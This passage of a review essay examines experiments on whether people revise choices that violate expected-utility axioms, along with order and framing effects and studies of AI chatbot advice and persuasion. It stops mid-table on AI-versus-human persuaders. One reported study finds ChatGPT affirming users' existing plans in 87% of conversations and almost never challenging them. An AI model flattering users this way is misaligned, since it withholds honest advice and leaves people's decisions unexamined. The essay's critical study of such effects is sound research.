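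To avoid explaining independence, the researchers split it into six simpler axioms, each of which requires the same choice in two of the formats. A student only had to look at two pictures and judge whether they called for the same choice. One of the six axioms, the reduction of compound lotteries, treats a gamble whose prizes are other gambles as a one-stage gamble. Together with transitivity and two technical assumptions, the six axioms imply expected utility theory.

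After both consistent and inconsistent pairs of choices, the Cornell team asked participants if the two situations were different enough to justify different choices. The consistent pairs served as placebos. Their revision rate was only 1.9%, against 46.0% for inconsistent pairs, which suggests that an invitation to revise rarely changes people's choices by itself. But the placebos cannot show how many people revise just because they read that their answers disagree, since participants do not read this after a consistent pair. Control axioms do test for this, but the Cornell team did not use them. Nielsen and Rehbeck did, but they left out placebos because they feared that extra prompts would wear people out.

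Benjamin and colleagues concede that their screens contained hints. On a typical screen, students read that they had chosen one option in one question "but" the other option in another, which suggests an error. The options also had the same letters in both formats, as if the answers should match. As a stricter placebo, they propose giving two truly different options the same label, or asking students whether they want to switch back to their first choices.

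The students' choices became much more consistent over two sessions held two to four weeks apart. The share of possible inconsistent pairs that they made fell from 22.4% at the start to 11.0% by the end of the first session, rose to 15.1% when they came back and chose afresh, and ended at 8.4%. Violations of reduction fell from 26.1% to 8.9%. This result is relevant to the gap Mongin found in the case against the Allais pattern, because few students still rejected reduction after seeing both versions of a gamble together. However, they never faced Allais's own problems, and all the probabilities were 50% or 25%.

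Violations of one axiom, which the researchers call the irrelevance of counterfactual choices, did not decline. In one format, a student plans what to do at 50 if her portfolio has fallen, choosing between $72,000 a year for sure and an even chance of $108,000 or $52,000. In the other format, she first chooses a portfolio at 35, and by taking the risky one she gives up a certain $100,000 a year. Under the axiom, having turned down that money should not affect the later choice. The students broke this axiom 13.9% of the time at the start and 14.2% at the end.

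Students received the same hints and repeated prompts for this axiom but still resisted it, which is some evidence that they weren't just making their answers match. Their resistance also has something in common with Allais's view that the value of a chance depends on what else might have happened. The researchers thought the lost $100,000 might serve as a reference point and lead people to take more risks, but they found about as many shifts towards caution as towards risk. It remains unclear why these students chose differently.

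The students said they were revising an initial mistake in 45.7% of cases, and picked "Answering all of these questions made me change what I want" in 38.4%. Only 0.6% of the answers cited what the experimenters wanted, although people may not notice or admit to such a motive. Benjamin and colleagues count both of the common answers as endorsements of the axiom because deliberation helped the students understand their own preferences. Taken literally, however, the second answer describes a changed preference, which may not correct anything. A preference learner that treated every revision as correcting a mistake would contradict the students' own account in more than a third of cases.

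There is modest evidence that students' revisions moved their choices towards stable preferences. Their initial choices in the two sessions agreed 68.1% of the time, and their final choices agreed 72.2% of the time. The revisions also tended slightly towards riskier options. In the researchers' statistical model, this shift comes from a fall in random error, with no change in the average taste for risk, but that conclusion depends on assuming a particular form of expected utility.

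### Revision with no rule in sight

Other experimenters let people revise their choices without mentioning any inconsistency. Breig and Feldman (2024) did this in *Revealing risky mistakes through revisions*, in the experiment where people made the same 25 risky choices twice. According to Benjamin and colleagues, after participants revised some of their answers, their average score on an index of consistency with expected utility rose from 0.676 to 0.761. A perfect score is 1, so the revisions closed about a quarter of the gap. They might have closed more of it if participants had been free to revise every answer.

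Nobody had shown these people a rule to obey, so their improvement gives a plausible minimum for how far thinking again moves people towards the theory. Nielsen and Rehbeck see a drawback in not showing the rule. If a person never learns what connects two of her choices, a researcher can tell that her answer changed but has little reason to think that she prefers the later one.

Gaudeul and Crosetto (2023), in *Fast, Then Slow*, avoided that difficulty with a task that had a right answer. They studied the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly inferior version of one option makes people more likely to choose that option. This effect violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is a different rule from the independence axiom. Participants had to buy a fixed amount of petrol as cheaply as possible from two or three offers and kept whatever money they didn't spend. They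 had 20 seconds, with an incentive to pick an offer immediately and switch if they found a better one.

The effect grew during the first few seconds and then shrank as people revised their choices. It disappeared in one experiment (111 participants) and fell to about a third of its peak in another (198 participants). The researchers could verify that these revisions were improvements, which nobody can do for a choice between a sure million and a gamble. But when the two main offers were equally cheap, so that people had no reason to prefer either, the irrelevant offer's effect remained large even with more time. Someone who finds two lotteries about equally attractive may be in a similar position.

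### Why the written arguments seemed less favourable to Savage

For independence, Nielsen and Rehbeck's results are closer to Slovic and Tversky's than their much stronger overall support for the standard axioms suggests. People changed their lotteries to fit independence in 34% of conflicts in the laboratory and 31% online. In Osnabrück, 53% of violators changed their choices to fit the axiom after reading Savage's argument, and in Slovic and Tversky's experiment up to 8 of 17 may have done so. These rates are not strictly comparable, because Nielsen and Rehbeck counted conflicts instead of people, included only people who had accepted the axiom, and let them keep their answers without choosing again. Still, these results don't suggest that showing people that their choices break a rule they accepted persuades them more than a written argument does. Much of Nielsen and Rehbeck's favourable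 overall result comes from axioms that the earlier experimenters were not testing, such as the one that requires the same choice in two identical problems, where people changed their lotteries in 79% of conflicts.

In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, 83% of people accepted independence, although Slovic and Tversky's participants had rated the argument against it as more convincing. To explain the difference, Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that earlier experimenters argued about particular problems, whereas they asked about a general principle. They also think their method spares people embarrassment. A participant who first meets the axiom when an expert explains that she has broken it may give in to save face, but one who accepted the rule beforehand is in effect taking her own advice. They seem right about the source of the pressure, but their method may not remove it. A person who accepted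 a rule half an hour earlier may feel bound to stand by it, which could be part of why people sometimes changed good choices to fit control axioms.

Benjamin and colleagues suspect that the results differed because Nielsen and Rehbeck, unlike earlier experimenters, did not spell out the reasons for breaking a rule. A simple rule is attractive on its own, and people think of reasons to break it, such as the regret of ending up with nothing after turning down a sure gain, only when they consider a particular gamble. Nielsen and Rehbeck's control axioms could not supply those reasons, because the reverse of independence gives nobody a good reason to reject independence.

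The 1979 study by MacCrimmon and Larsson supports this explanation over the idea that general principles inherently favour Savage. Its participants also saw rules as general statements with no gamble attached, but they typically preferred the rules that justify departing from expected utility. Nielsen and Rehbeck included no such rule. Their 83% is the share of people who would rather follow independence than decide for themselves, without having been shown Allais's argument.

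## How order and wording decide which choice gets changed

Someone who accepts independence and wants to obey it still has to decide which answer to change. Changing SR' to either SS' or RR' satisfies the axiom equally well. The usual summary figure in these experiments is the share of people who end up complying, which counts both changes together. A preference learner has to distinguish them because they imply opposite attitudes to risk.

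### Two ways to become consistent

Set the utility of nothing at 0 and the utility of $1 million at 1. By the algebra of Allais's problems, RR' then puts u(5) above 1.1 and SS' puts it below. To apply this to other decisions, the learner needs a general formula for utility. Economists often assume constant relative risk aversion, which means that a person's willingness to gamble with a given fraction of her wealth does not depend on how rich she is. A single coefficient, γ, measures her caution, and someone with a γ of zero cares only about the average payout. For a person with no other wealth and a γ below 1,

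u(x) = x^(1 − γ),

with x in millions of dollars. The two repairs meet where 5^(1 − γ) = 1.1, so the dividing line is

γ = 1 − (ln 1.1 / ln 5) ≈ 0.94.

RR' implies a coefficient below 0.94 and SS' one above it.

The exact figure should not be taken too seriously, because it rests on the extreme assumption that the person has no other wealth. Someone on the dividing line would trade a 50% chance of $5 million for about $40. At a γ of 1 or more, the formula makes ending up with nothing infinitely bad, so it cannot rank the gambles in Problem 2. If the person already has $100,000, the dividing line moves to about 1.9, and someone on it would value the same chance at a more believable $110,000.

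Estimates for real people fall on both sides of each line. From their students' first choices, Benjamin and colleagues estimated a typical coefficient of about 0.67, which would lead to RR'. They also cite a study of older Americans that put the tenth percentile at 2.5 and the ninetieth at 16, which would lead most of them to SS'. So a learner can't infer from general knowledge about people's tastes which repair suits a particular person who chose SR'.

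A guide can influence which choice a person changes by treating the other as settled. Suppose someone took the sure million in Problem 1 and the riskier option in Problem 2 (SR'). One guide might point out her choice in Problem 1 and ask whether she wants to bring Problem 2 into line, while another might start from Problem 2 and ask about Problem 1. Both urge only consistency, and neither says anything false. But if 100 people who had chosen SR' all went along, the first guide would produce 100 cases of SS' and the second 100 cases of RR'. A system learning from these answers would conclude that the first group was cautious and the second was bold.

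Real people would not all go along, and there is less evidence on which answer they change than on how often they change one. The Cornell experiment helps because its wording did not suggest which answer to change. Students had to say which of two conflicting choices better represented their preference, and the software randomized which one appeared at the top. The students drifted only slightly towards riskier options. In the simplest choices, the share of risky answers rose by 0.37 percentage points per stage, or about 1.5 points over the four stages of a session.

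Benjamin and colleagues attribute this drift to a fall in random error. The typical student's estimated taste favoured the risky option in every set of gambles, so errors mostly showed up as cautious answers. If this explanation is right, the drift's direction depended on the gambles offered, and less generous ones could have moved the same students towards caution. Unlike Allais's conflicts, the conflicts in this study each involved the same choice in two formats.

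### Which argument comes last

Even a guide who presents both Savage's argument and Allais's has to put one of them first. The best-known account of how this matters is the belief-adjustment model, which the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published in 1992. In the model, a person gives a claim some degree of support, S, between 0 and 1. Here the claim could be that she should follow the independence axiom. She takes in arguments one at a time, and each moves her support by an amount that depends on the argument's strength, s, and on how far her support can still move in that direction:

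after an argument for the claim, S becomes S + β(1 − S)s;

after an argument against it, S becomes S − αSs.

The coefficients β and α measure how sensitive she is to supporting and opposing arguments, respectively. An opposing argument weakens a strongly held belief more than a weakly held one, because the strongly held belief has more support to lose.

Suppose she starts at 0.5, the two arguments are equally strong at 0.6, and both sensitivities are 1.

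| Order | Start | After the first argument | After the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| For, then against | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| Against, then for | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.68 |

If she follows the axiom whenever her support for it is above one half, the order of the arguments decides what she does. These numbers are illustrative, but the pattern is general. When both sensitivities are 1, the gap between the two orders equals the product of the two strengths, here 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, whatever her initial support. Two weak arguments of strength 0.2 would give a gap of only 0.04. If both arguments support the axiom, or both oppose it, order makes no difference.

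The last argument's advantage, called a recency effect, depends on the person updating her opinion after each argument. Hogarth and Einhorn expected this when people give an opinion after every item, or when the items are complex enough to need digesting separately. If the items are short and simple and she answers only once, at the end, they assumed that she anchors on the first item and makes a single adjustment for the rest, which gives the first argument the advantage (a primacy effect). Long series also favour early items, because people become less responsive as they go on. A guide who asks "what do you think now?" after each argument could therefore shift the advantage from the first argument to the last. A conversation in which the person replies to each point is closer to giving an opinion after every item.

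*Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) explains that accounting researchers took up the model because auditors receive evidence piece by piece. The experiments in *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) supported two of the model's predictions. Conflicting evidence produced recency effects, and these were larger when the conflicting items were further apart in subjective value. The effects persisted even after training meant to help participants understand the task.

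In the wider literature, some studies find primacy and others find recency, and recency can fade as people practise a task. Much of the evidence also comes from judgements about facts, such as whether a company's accounts are accurate. Applying it to arguments about axioms assumes that people process both in the same way. A direct test would give everybody both Savage's and Allais's texts and randomize which came first.

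### Order effects among philosophers

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of moral scenarios in different orders. Order affected the philosophers about as much as the comparison groups, even though philosophers weigh arguments for a living.

Their larger 2015 study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, had 497 respondents with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each rated two versions of the trolley problem on a seven-point scale from extremely good to extremely bad. In Switch, someone diverts a runaway boxcar away from five people and onto a track where it kills one. The other version was either Push, where someone shoves a person into the boxcar's path to save the five, or Drop, where someone pulls a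 lever that drops the person there.

| Respondents who gave both cases the same rating | Switch first | Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| Push and Switch, all respondents | 24% | 45% |
| Drop and Switch, all respondents | 46% | 70% |
| Either pair, philosophy professors specializing in ethics | 26% | 56% |
| Either pair, all other philosophers | 42% | 52% |

The ethics specialists seemed the most affected, but this comparison included only 99 of them, and their difference from other philosophers was not statistically significant. In the main comparison, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no difference in susceptibility between philosophers and non-philosophers, although they had enough participants to detect even a small one. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about these cases before the study were no more resistant.

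The order effects were just as large among respondents who were asked to reflect. This half of the respondents had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. They took about twice as long as the others. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), a Daily Nous guest post about later research on philosophers, reports that other studies have since confirmed the findings on order.

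Order changed the ratings of Switch more than those of Push. On a scale where higher is worse, Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, while Push averaged 5.5 when first and 5.2 when second. Many people who judged Push first carried that verdict over to Switch, but judging Switch first had much less influence on Push. This is also the opposite of the recency effect, because ratings of the second case shifted towards those of the first.

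If choices about gambles behave in the same way, a guide who starts with a person's firmer answer would often get a second answer consistent with it, while one who starts with the weaker answer might leave the two in conflict. This is only an analogy, because the respondents were judging right and wrong, and nobody told them that their answers conflicted.

A second part of the study did involve risk. Respondents read about a disaster, such as a disease expected to kill 800 people, and chose between two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Other respondents read the same options described by how many people would die. Among philosophers, 32% took the gamble when they read about lives saved and 79% when they read about deaths. Among non-philosophers, the figures were 43% and 83%.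 An AI system that treated these answers as evidence of attitudes to risk would conclude from the first wording that most philosophers avoid risk, and from the second that most seek it.

Some of this may be reasonable. The psychologist David Mandel argues that, in a version with 600 people at risk, people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400", so the two descriptions would give different information. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect on both scenarios. But answers to the second scenario were closer to an even split, as though people had carried something over from the first.

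Order may also affect which general principles people accept, but the evidence is mixed. In the 2012 study, 62% or 46% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect, depending on the order of the cases. This doctrine holds that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them. The 2015 study did not replicate the effect: the figures were 59% and 62%. The choice of cases did influence a different principle. After seeing Drop, 32% of philosophers said that harming someone in a personal, face-to-face way was morally better than harming them impersonally, compared with 22% after seeing Push. Similarly, in Nielsen and Rehbeck's method, showing people some lotteries before they chose their rules might have changed which rules they accepted.

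Writing down reasons may do more than a pause. Benjamin and colleagues review two papers in which people had to do so before making risky choices. In a 1991 experiment by Miller and Fagley, this removed the difference between the choices people made when outcomes were worded as "lives saved" and as "lives lost". Sieck and Yates found in 1997 that it only reduced the difference in all three of their experiments. On some other kinds of problem, though, explaining one's reasoning makes performance worse.

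### Tickets, marbles and matching branches

The layout of a gamble can change choices without any argument. Savage's ticket table lowers the rate of inconsistent choices on Allais's problems, from about 60% to 40% in a 2012 study by Incekara-Hafalir and Stecher that Harman and Gonzalez cite. Harman and Gonzalez could also see which answers changed, because they showed the same 100 people each problem both as text and as a table. They used three versions: the original structure with prizes of 1,000 and 5,000, the same structure with prizes of 10,000 and 14,000, and a simpler pair. In the simpler pair, people chose between a sure 30,000 and an even chance of 60,000, and then between gambles with one tenth of those chances.

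| Version | Safer option in Problem 1, text → table | Safer option in Problem 2, text → table | Inconsistent people, text → table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 5,000 | 58% → 54% | 11% → 36% | 49 → 36 |
| 10,000 and 14,000 | 76% → 73% | 26% → 67% | 60 → 26 |
| 30,000 and 60,000 | 95% → 89% | 75% → 85% | 26 → 16 |

In the first two versions, nearly all the net movement was in Problem 2, towards the safer option. Savage made the same change, and the pattern suggests that the table leads people to SS' more than to RR'. With prizes of 10,000 and 14,000, the table turned a large majority for the riskier gamble in Problem 2 into a large majority for the safer one. The choices were hypothetical, and people were comparing formats rather than revising an earlier answer, but these results are the closest evidence here on which of the two Allais choices people change.

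Savage would say that the table helps people to reason as he did, by ignoring the tickets on which both options pay the same. Another possible explanation depends only on how many times each outcome appears. The text describes S' as a single 11% chance of winning, but the table shows the win in two columns, ticket 1 and tickets 2–11. The table also splits the 90% chance of nothing in R' into two columns. If people give an outcome more weight when they see it twice, the table makes S' look better and R' look worse, even to someone who never notices that some tickets pay the same under both options.

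Birnbaum and Schmidt (2010), in *Allais Paradoxes Can be Reversed by Presenting Choices in Canonical Split Form*, tested this kind of effect on 211 students in two studies. The students chose between urns of 100 marbles, and three of them played one of their choices for real money. One of the main comparisons used these two problems, here with the first study's prizes:

| | Safer urn | Riskier urn |
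|---|---|---|
| Low shared prize | 20 marbles pay $40, 80 pay $2 | 10 pay $98, 90 pay $2 |
| High shared prize | 80 pay $98, 20 pay $40 | 90 pay $98, 10 pay $2 |

The second problem is the same as the first except that 80 marbles in each urn pay $98 instead of $2, so independence requires the same choice in both. The split form listed the same marbles in matching groups, without changing the odds or prizes. In the first problem, for example, the 20 marbles paying $40 were listed as two groups of 10, and the 90 paying $2 as a group of 10 and a group of 80.

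Each student answered every question twice so that the researchers could separate slips from real preferences. If a student slips with probability e each time, the chance that she answers "riskier" and then "safer" is e(1 − e), whichever urn she really prefers. The rate of changed answers therefore gives an estimate of e, which the researchers used to correct their results for slips.

| Pattern across the two problems | Merged form, study 1 / study 2 | Split form, study 1 / study 2 |
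|---|---|---|
| Same type of urn in both | 52% / 32% | 69% / 72% |
| Allais direction: riskier with the low shared prize, safer with the high one | 48% / 65% | 6% / 11% |
| Opposite direction | 0% / 3% | 25% / 17% |

Splitting reduced the number of violations and changed their direction. Birnbaum and Schmidt explain both effects by saying that a gamble looks better when its best prize appears in more than one group, and worse when its lowest prize does. In the model they favour, an outcome with probability p gets a basic weight of p^0.7, so a single 20% chance has a weight of about 0.32, while two separate 10% chances have a combined weight of about 0.40.

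Splitting does not always reverse the Allais effect, though. In another pair of problems, 67% of students in the first study and 74% in the second violated independence in the Allais direction in the merged form. After splitting, there were no violations in the first study, and 7% of students in the second still violated independence in the usual direction. The problems most like Allais's own, one of which offered a sure $40, barely showed his effect even in the merged form. In the first study, 64% preferred the riskier urn when the shared prize was low, and 60% preferred it when the alternative was the sure $40. After splitting, 40% and 61% did, which is a reversal. But these prizes were small, and Birnbaum had earlier found that most people take the sure thing when prizes are very large.

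### Whether a clearer format also argues

The best reason to call the table informative is that Harman and Gonzalez's participants made fewer plain errors with it than with text. The table would also help someone who wanted to follow independence but couldn't find the part that two gambles share.

But in Birnbaum and Schmidt's first pair, where the matching groups were plainly visible, 31% and 28% of students still violated independence, and more of them did so in the opposite direction to Allais's than in his. If the split form only revealed the axiom, violations should have become less common without reversing direction. Repeated exposure doesn't guarantee fewer violations either. Harman and Gonzalez describe an experiment in which van de Kuilen and Wakker had people make 15 Allais-type choices from Savage's table. One group saw no outcomes and kept violating expected utility. Violations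 fell only in the group that rolled a die after each choice and saw what it had won.

The guide also has to decide how to split the gambles, and people can respond differently to two splits of the same pair. In one of Birnbaum and Schmidt's problems, 34% of students in the first study preferred the riskier urn when the groups matched. Only 17% did when the researchers instead divided up the safer urn's top prize and the riskier urn's lowest prize, and 9% did in the merged form. All three descriptions were accurate. A guide could defend the matching version by saying it makes the axiom easiest to apply, but that is a reason to use it only if the person already wants to apply the axiom.

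Plain text can also steer the choice. It merges the winning tickets of S' into "11%" next to the "10%" of R', which makes it easy to treat the chances as equal and choose the larger prize. Benjamin and colleagues found a similar problem with two-stage gambles. When the diagram showed both stages, 25% of the students chose one option, compared with 43% when it showed only the final odds, although both diagrams described the same lottery.

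Some features of a display turn out to be harmless. The Cornell team showed half the students every decision tree upside down, and this made a statistically significant difference on only one of 41 screens, which is no more than chance would produce. Splitting and merging have much larger effects, and the person choosing is unlikely to notice them because she normally sees only one version of each gamble.

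## Authority and persuasive conversation: what AI advice does to choices

In most of the experiments so far, the guide was text on a screen. In a conversation, a guide can also recommend an answer, claim expertise and keep arguing until the person gives in. The guide can change her answer in three ways. She may find its reasons convincing. She may defer, which means changing her answer because of the recommendation itself, without judging the reasons behind it. Or she may want to please whoever is asking, which produces demand effects.

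When someone moves from SR' to SS', a preference learner cannot infer from the choice alone why she moved. If the guide's reasons convinced her, her new choice is good evidence of what she thinks of the gambles. If she deferred to the guide, it is mainly evidence that she trusts the guide, and if she was being polite, it is hardly evidence of anything.

### Measuring the wish to please

People in an experiment always form some idea of why the researchers are asking, so nobody can remove demand effects entirely. Jonathan de Quidt, Johannes Haushofer and Christopher Roth proposed a way to bound the size of these effects in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (2018). They deliberately create pressure in both directions. Two randomly chosen groups do the same task, but one reads that the researchers expect people with these instructions to choose more of something than they normally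 would, and the other reads that the researchers expect them to choose less.

The method assumes that people who lean at all lean towards what they think the researchers want, and that the deliberate hint is at least as strong as any hint already in the experiment. If both assumptions hold, the answer people would give without any pressure lies between the averages of the two groups.

The same idea gives limits for the effect of an argument. Among people who read the argument, let H₁ be the share who comply with an axiom after a hint in favour of complying, and L₁ the share who comply after a hint against it. Let H₀ and L₀ be the same shares among people who read no argument. The argument's own effect is then

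at least L₁ − H₀ and at most H₁ − L₀.

If the hints gave 56% and 50% with the argument, and 26% and 20% without it, the argument would have raised compliance by between 24 and 36 percentage points. (These numbers are invented.)

De Quidt and colleagues applied the method to 11 standard tasks. With mild hints like those above, the two groups differed by 0.13 standard deviations on average. When one group was instead told that choosing more would do the researchers a favour, and the other that choosing less would, the average difference was about 0.6 standard deviations. For a choice between two options on which people split evenly, these differences are equivalent to 6.5 and 30 percentage points.

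Pressure could explain a good deal of the 53% switching rate among violators in Osnabrück if it was strong, but only a small part if it was mild. The pressure was probably closer to mild, given the on-screen instructions and Kruse's comparison of one argument with both.

A chatbot that argues for one side for ten minutes makes the desired answer much more obvious than a single sentence about what the researchers expect does, so the figure of 0.13 may be far too low for such a conversation. The AI studies below rely on other safeguards, such as hiding the purpose of the conversation or asking the same question again months later.

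### Advice with and without reasons

If people follow advice because of its reasons, they should be less likely to follow it when the reasons are removed. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, tested this on 1,269 people with a version of the trolley problem in which pushing a stranger off a bridge would save five others. Before giving a judgement, each person read a short transcript that advised for or against sacrificing one life to save five. The recommendations were answers that ChatGPT had given in December 2022. In half the transcripts, the researchers deleted the argument and kept only the recommendation. They also told some people that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a moral adviser.

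| Adviser and advice | Thought pushing was right, after advice for it | Thought pushing was right, after advice against it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without an argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral adviser, with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser, without an argument | 78% | 19% |

People followed all four kinds of advice about equally, and neither the argument nor the label made a statistically significant difference. They did find advice with an argument more plausible, and they gave the moral adviser more authority than ChatGPT. Krügel and colleagues think that people find a dilemma unpleasant, take any advice that relieves them of it, and justify this to themselves afterwards. Among people who followed the advice, those who believed it came from ChatGPT rated the same text more plausible than those who believed it came from a moral adviser (4.31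 against 3.79 on a scale from 0 to 6, for advice with an argument). Perhaps they were making up for ChatGPT's lack of authority.

The gaps between the two columns are very large, but no group judged the case without advice, so we can't tell whether the advice for pushing or the advice against it had more effect. The researchers also excluded everyone who could not say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. They set this rule in advance, but it may have removed people who gave the advice little attention.

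Another reason the arguments might have added nothing here is that people who read only the recommendation could supply the argument themselves. Anyone who hears about the bridge can see that five lives are more than one, and that pushing a stranger to his death is terrible. Few people who meet the Allais problems would think of Savage's table on their own, so an argument could make more difference there.

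Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) used more ordinary dilemmas in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*. In one, a man has promised to sell his old laptop to his uncle for $200, then finds he could get $300 online. Participants answered on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the generous one.

The first of the three studies had 189 participants. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but half of the participants believed that a philosopher with a doctorate had written it. This half trusted their adviser more than the other half did, but followed the advice no more often. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than people who read generous advice.

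In the second study, 490 people answered a dilemma, tried out a chatbot called AdviceAI, read its advice on the dilemma and answered again. While half of them were trying it out, the chatbot gave ridiculous answers, such as telling someone with lazy teammates to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and buy at least three varieties of potted plants. This half rated its advice at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50, compared with 38 in the other half. Yet the two groups did not differ significantly in how far they followed its later, ordinary advice about the laptop or about selling a used car. The average answer moved by 18.5 points.

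The third study gave all 663 participants selfish advice but varied the reasons. Some participants got good reasons, some got only a neutral restatement of the problem, and some got absurd reasons, for example that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200. Advice with only the restatement moved answers 7 points in the selfish direction. The published averages imply a shift of about 10 points for advice with good reasons, which was not significantly more. Advice with absurd reasons moved answers 7 points the other way, which the researchers had not predicted.

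Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to one piece of advice at a time, and that the adviser's record and the quality of its reasons matter little as long as nothing in the advice looks obviously wrong. This reading is reasonable, but the evidence that good reasons add nothing is weak. The researchers chose their sample size to detect a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation, about 9 points on this scale, so they could easily have missed a difference of 3 points.

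The wish to please the researcher could also produce all three results. Showing participants a recommendation and then repeating the question gives them a fairly clear hint about the answer, while showing them a paragraph about sentient laptops seems to invite them to disagree. Neither team used hints like those of de Quidt and colleagues, so their experiments can't show whether participants were deferring to the advice or being polite to the researcher. The experiments do make it doubtful that the reasons caused most of the effect.

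### Advice that people liked but did not follow

In both sets of experiments, people gave their opinion about somebody else's dilemma, and their answers had no consequences. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used a decision about real money. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided beforehand how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The final sample was 572 people, about a quarter of whom served as the human advisers.

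People who had talked to the AI system found the advice much more convincing (by 0.91 standard deviations) than people who had talked to a human. They also rated their adviser as more rational and more trustworthy. But they gave an average of £25.80, while people gave £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after no advice. The differences between these amounts were not statistically significant.

By the published figures, the true effect of AI advice compared with no advice could be anything from a reduction of about £10 to an increase of about £1, so the result does not establish that the advice had no effect. An average can also stay the same because changes in opposite directions cancel out, as they did in Osnabrück. A few of Maier's participants changed their planned donation by more than £50 during the conversation.

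Most people, however, ended up close to where they had started. The transcripts suggest this was because ChatGPT, which the researchers had not told to persuade anyone, mostly went along with what people already wanted. It affirmed their plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and almost never challenged them. The amounts it suggested averaged £36.70, nearly the same as the human advisers' £35.90. But when the researchers asked the model to make the decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times.

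This explains much of the contrast with the moral dilemmas. There the researchers chose the direction of the advice at random, so many people were advised against their own inclination, whereas in the donation experiment the adviser adjusted to the person. An assistant that did the same with the Allais problems might approve of SR' with one user and of SS' with another, and change neither user's choices. Maier and colleagues also give a good reason not to measure influence by users' ratings, since people may call advice convincing when it agrees with them.

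### Chatbots with instructions to persuade

The results are different when someone tells the system which position to argue for. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked Americans about defence spending on a scale from 1 (substantially decrease) to 8 (substantially increase), before and after they talked with one of three chatbots. The researchers instructed one chatbot to argue for lower spending, one to argue for higher spending, and one to stay neutral. Both persuasive chatbots appealed to fiscal conservatism without naming it.

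Support for spending fell by 0.44 points after people talked with the chatbot that argued for less, fell by 0.25 after the neutral one, and rose by 0.18 after the one that argued for more. The chatbot that argued for more spending therefore raised support by 0.43 points relative to the neutral one (p = 0.009), or about 0.4 standard deviations. The effect of the chatbot that argued for less did not differ significantly from that of the neutral one (p = 0.41). The analysis covers 336 of the 514 people recruited, because the rest had connection problems, stopped early or did not finish the survey. The study measured the change in opinions only at the end of the session.

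The paper attributes this effect to framing an issue in terms of someone's values. But the persuasive chatbots differed from the neutral one both in appealing to fiscal conservatism and in arguing for one side. The experiment can't separate these two differences, and one-sided argument may explain the whole effect.

Wise and colleagues also report that the chatbots often backfired, pushing people further towards their original view. Their figures give little support for this. After talking to the chatbot that argued for lower spending, 12 of 35 conservatives wanted more spending than before, but so did 9 of 35 who had talked to the neutral one. They count over half of liberals as having resisted the chatbot that argued for higher spending, but most of these people kept the same answer. Only 11% of liberals moved in the opposite direction, compared with 13% with the neutral chatbot.

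In a Hong Kong experiment, the direction in which a chatbot argued depended on each person's first answer, which makes the experiment closer to the loop in which a guide detects a violation and argues against it. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that 53 young adults rated how immoral eight events were on a scale from 1 to 9. In one event, a manager promoted a relative who performs badly. After each rating, the person talked to a chatbot for five minutes. In four rounds, the chatbot discussed the event and tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. In the other four, it chatted about harmless subjects such as cats and dogs. Forty-seven people rated the events again about two weeks later.

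| Ratings | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Unrelated conversation (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The chatbot always pushed extreme ratings towards the middle, and extreme ratings tend to move that way by themselves. Someone who gives an 8 partly by chance will probably give a lower number next time. The last row of the table can't correct for this regression to the mean, because it mixes high ratings that might fall with low ones that might rise.

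In their supplement, the researchers therefore split the control conversations, which were on unrelated topics, by whether the first rating was above or below 5. Immediately after the conversation, ratings still moved more when the chatbot had argued about the event, clearly for strictness (p = 0.008) and only just for leniency (p = 0.045). This is decent evidence of a short-term effect, although some of it may come from spending five minutes thinking about the event, which people in the control conversations did not do.

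The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. Over the next two weeks, high ratings also fell significantly for events the chatbot had not discussed, while the ratings it had lowered stayed about the same. The difference between the two groups therefore shrank, although Teng and colleagues take the stable ratings as a sign that persuasion lasted. The split analysis compares the first rating with the second and the second with the third, but not the first with the third, which is the comparison needed to judge whether the effect lasted. The title's reference to moral values also seems too strong, because the researchers picked events that people in a pilot study had rated near the middle of the scale, without much confidence.

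The same problem affects any guide that chooses its argument according to the person's first choice, as the Osnabrück software did.

### AI systems against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, avoided most of these problems with much larger samples, random assignment and several comparison groups. Their four experiments included 6,923 people as targets of persuasion. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with either a human or one of several recent AI models, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

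| Human persuaders | Effect compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
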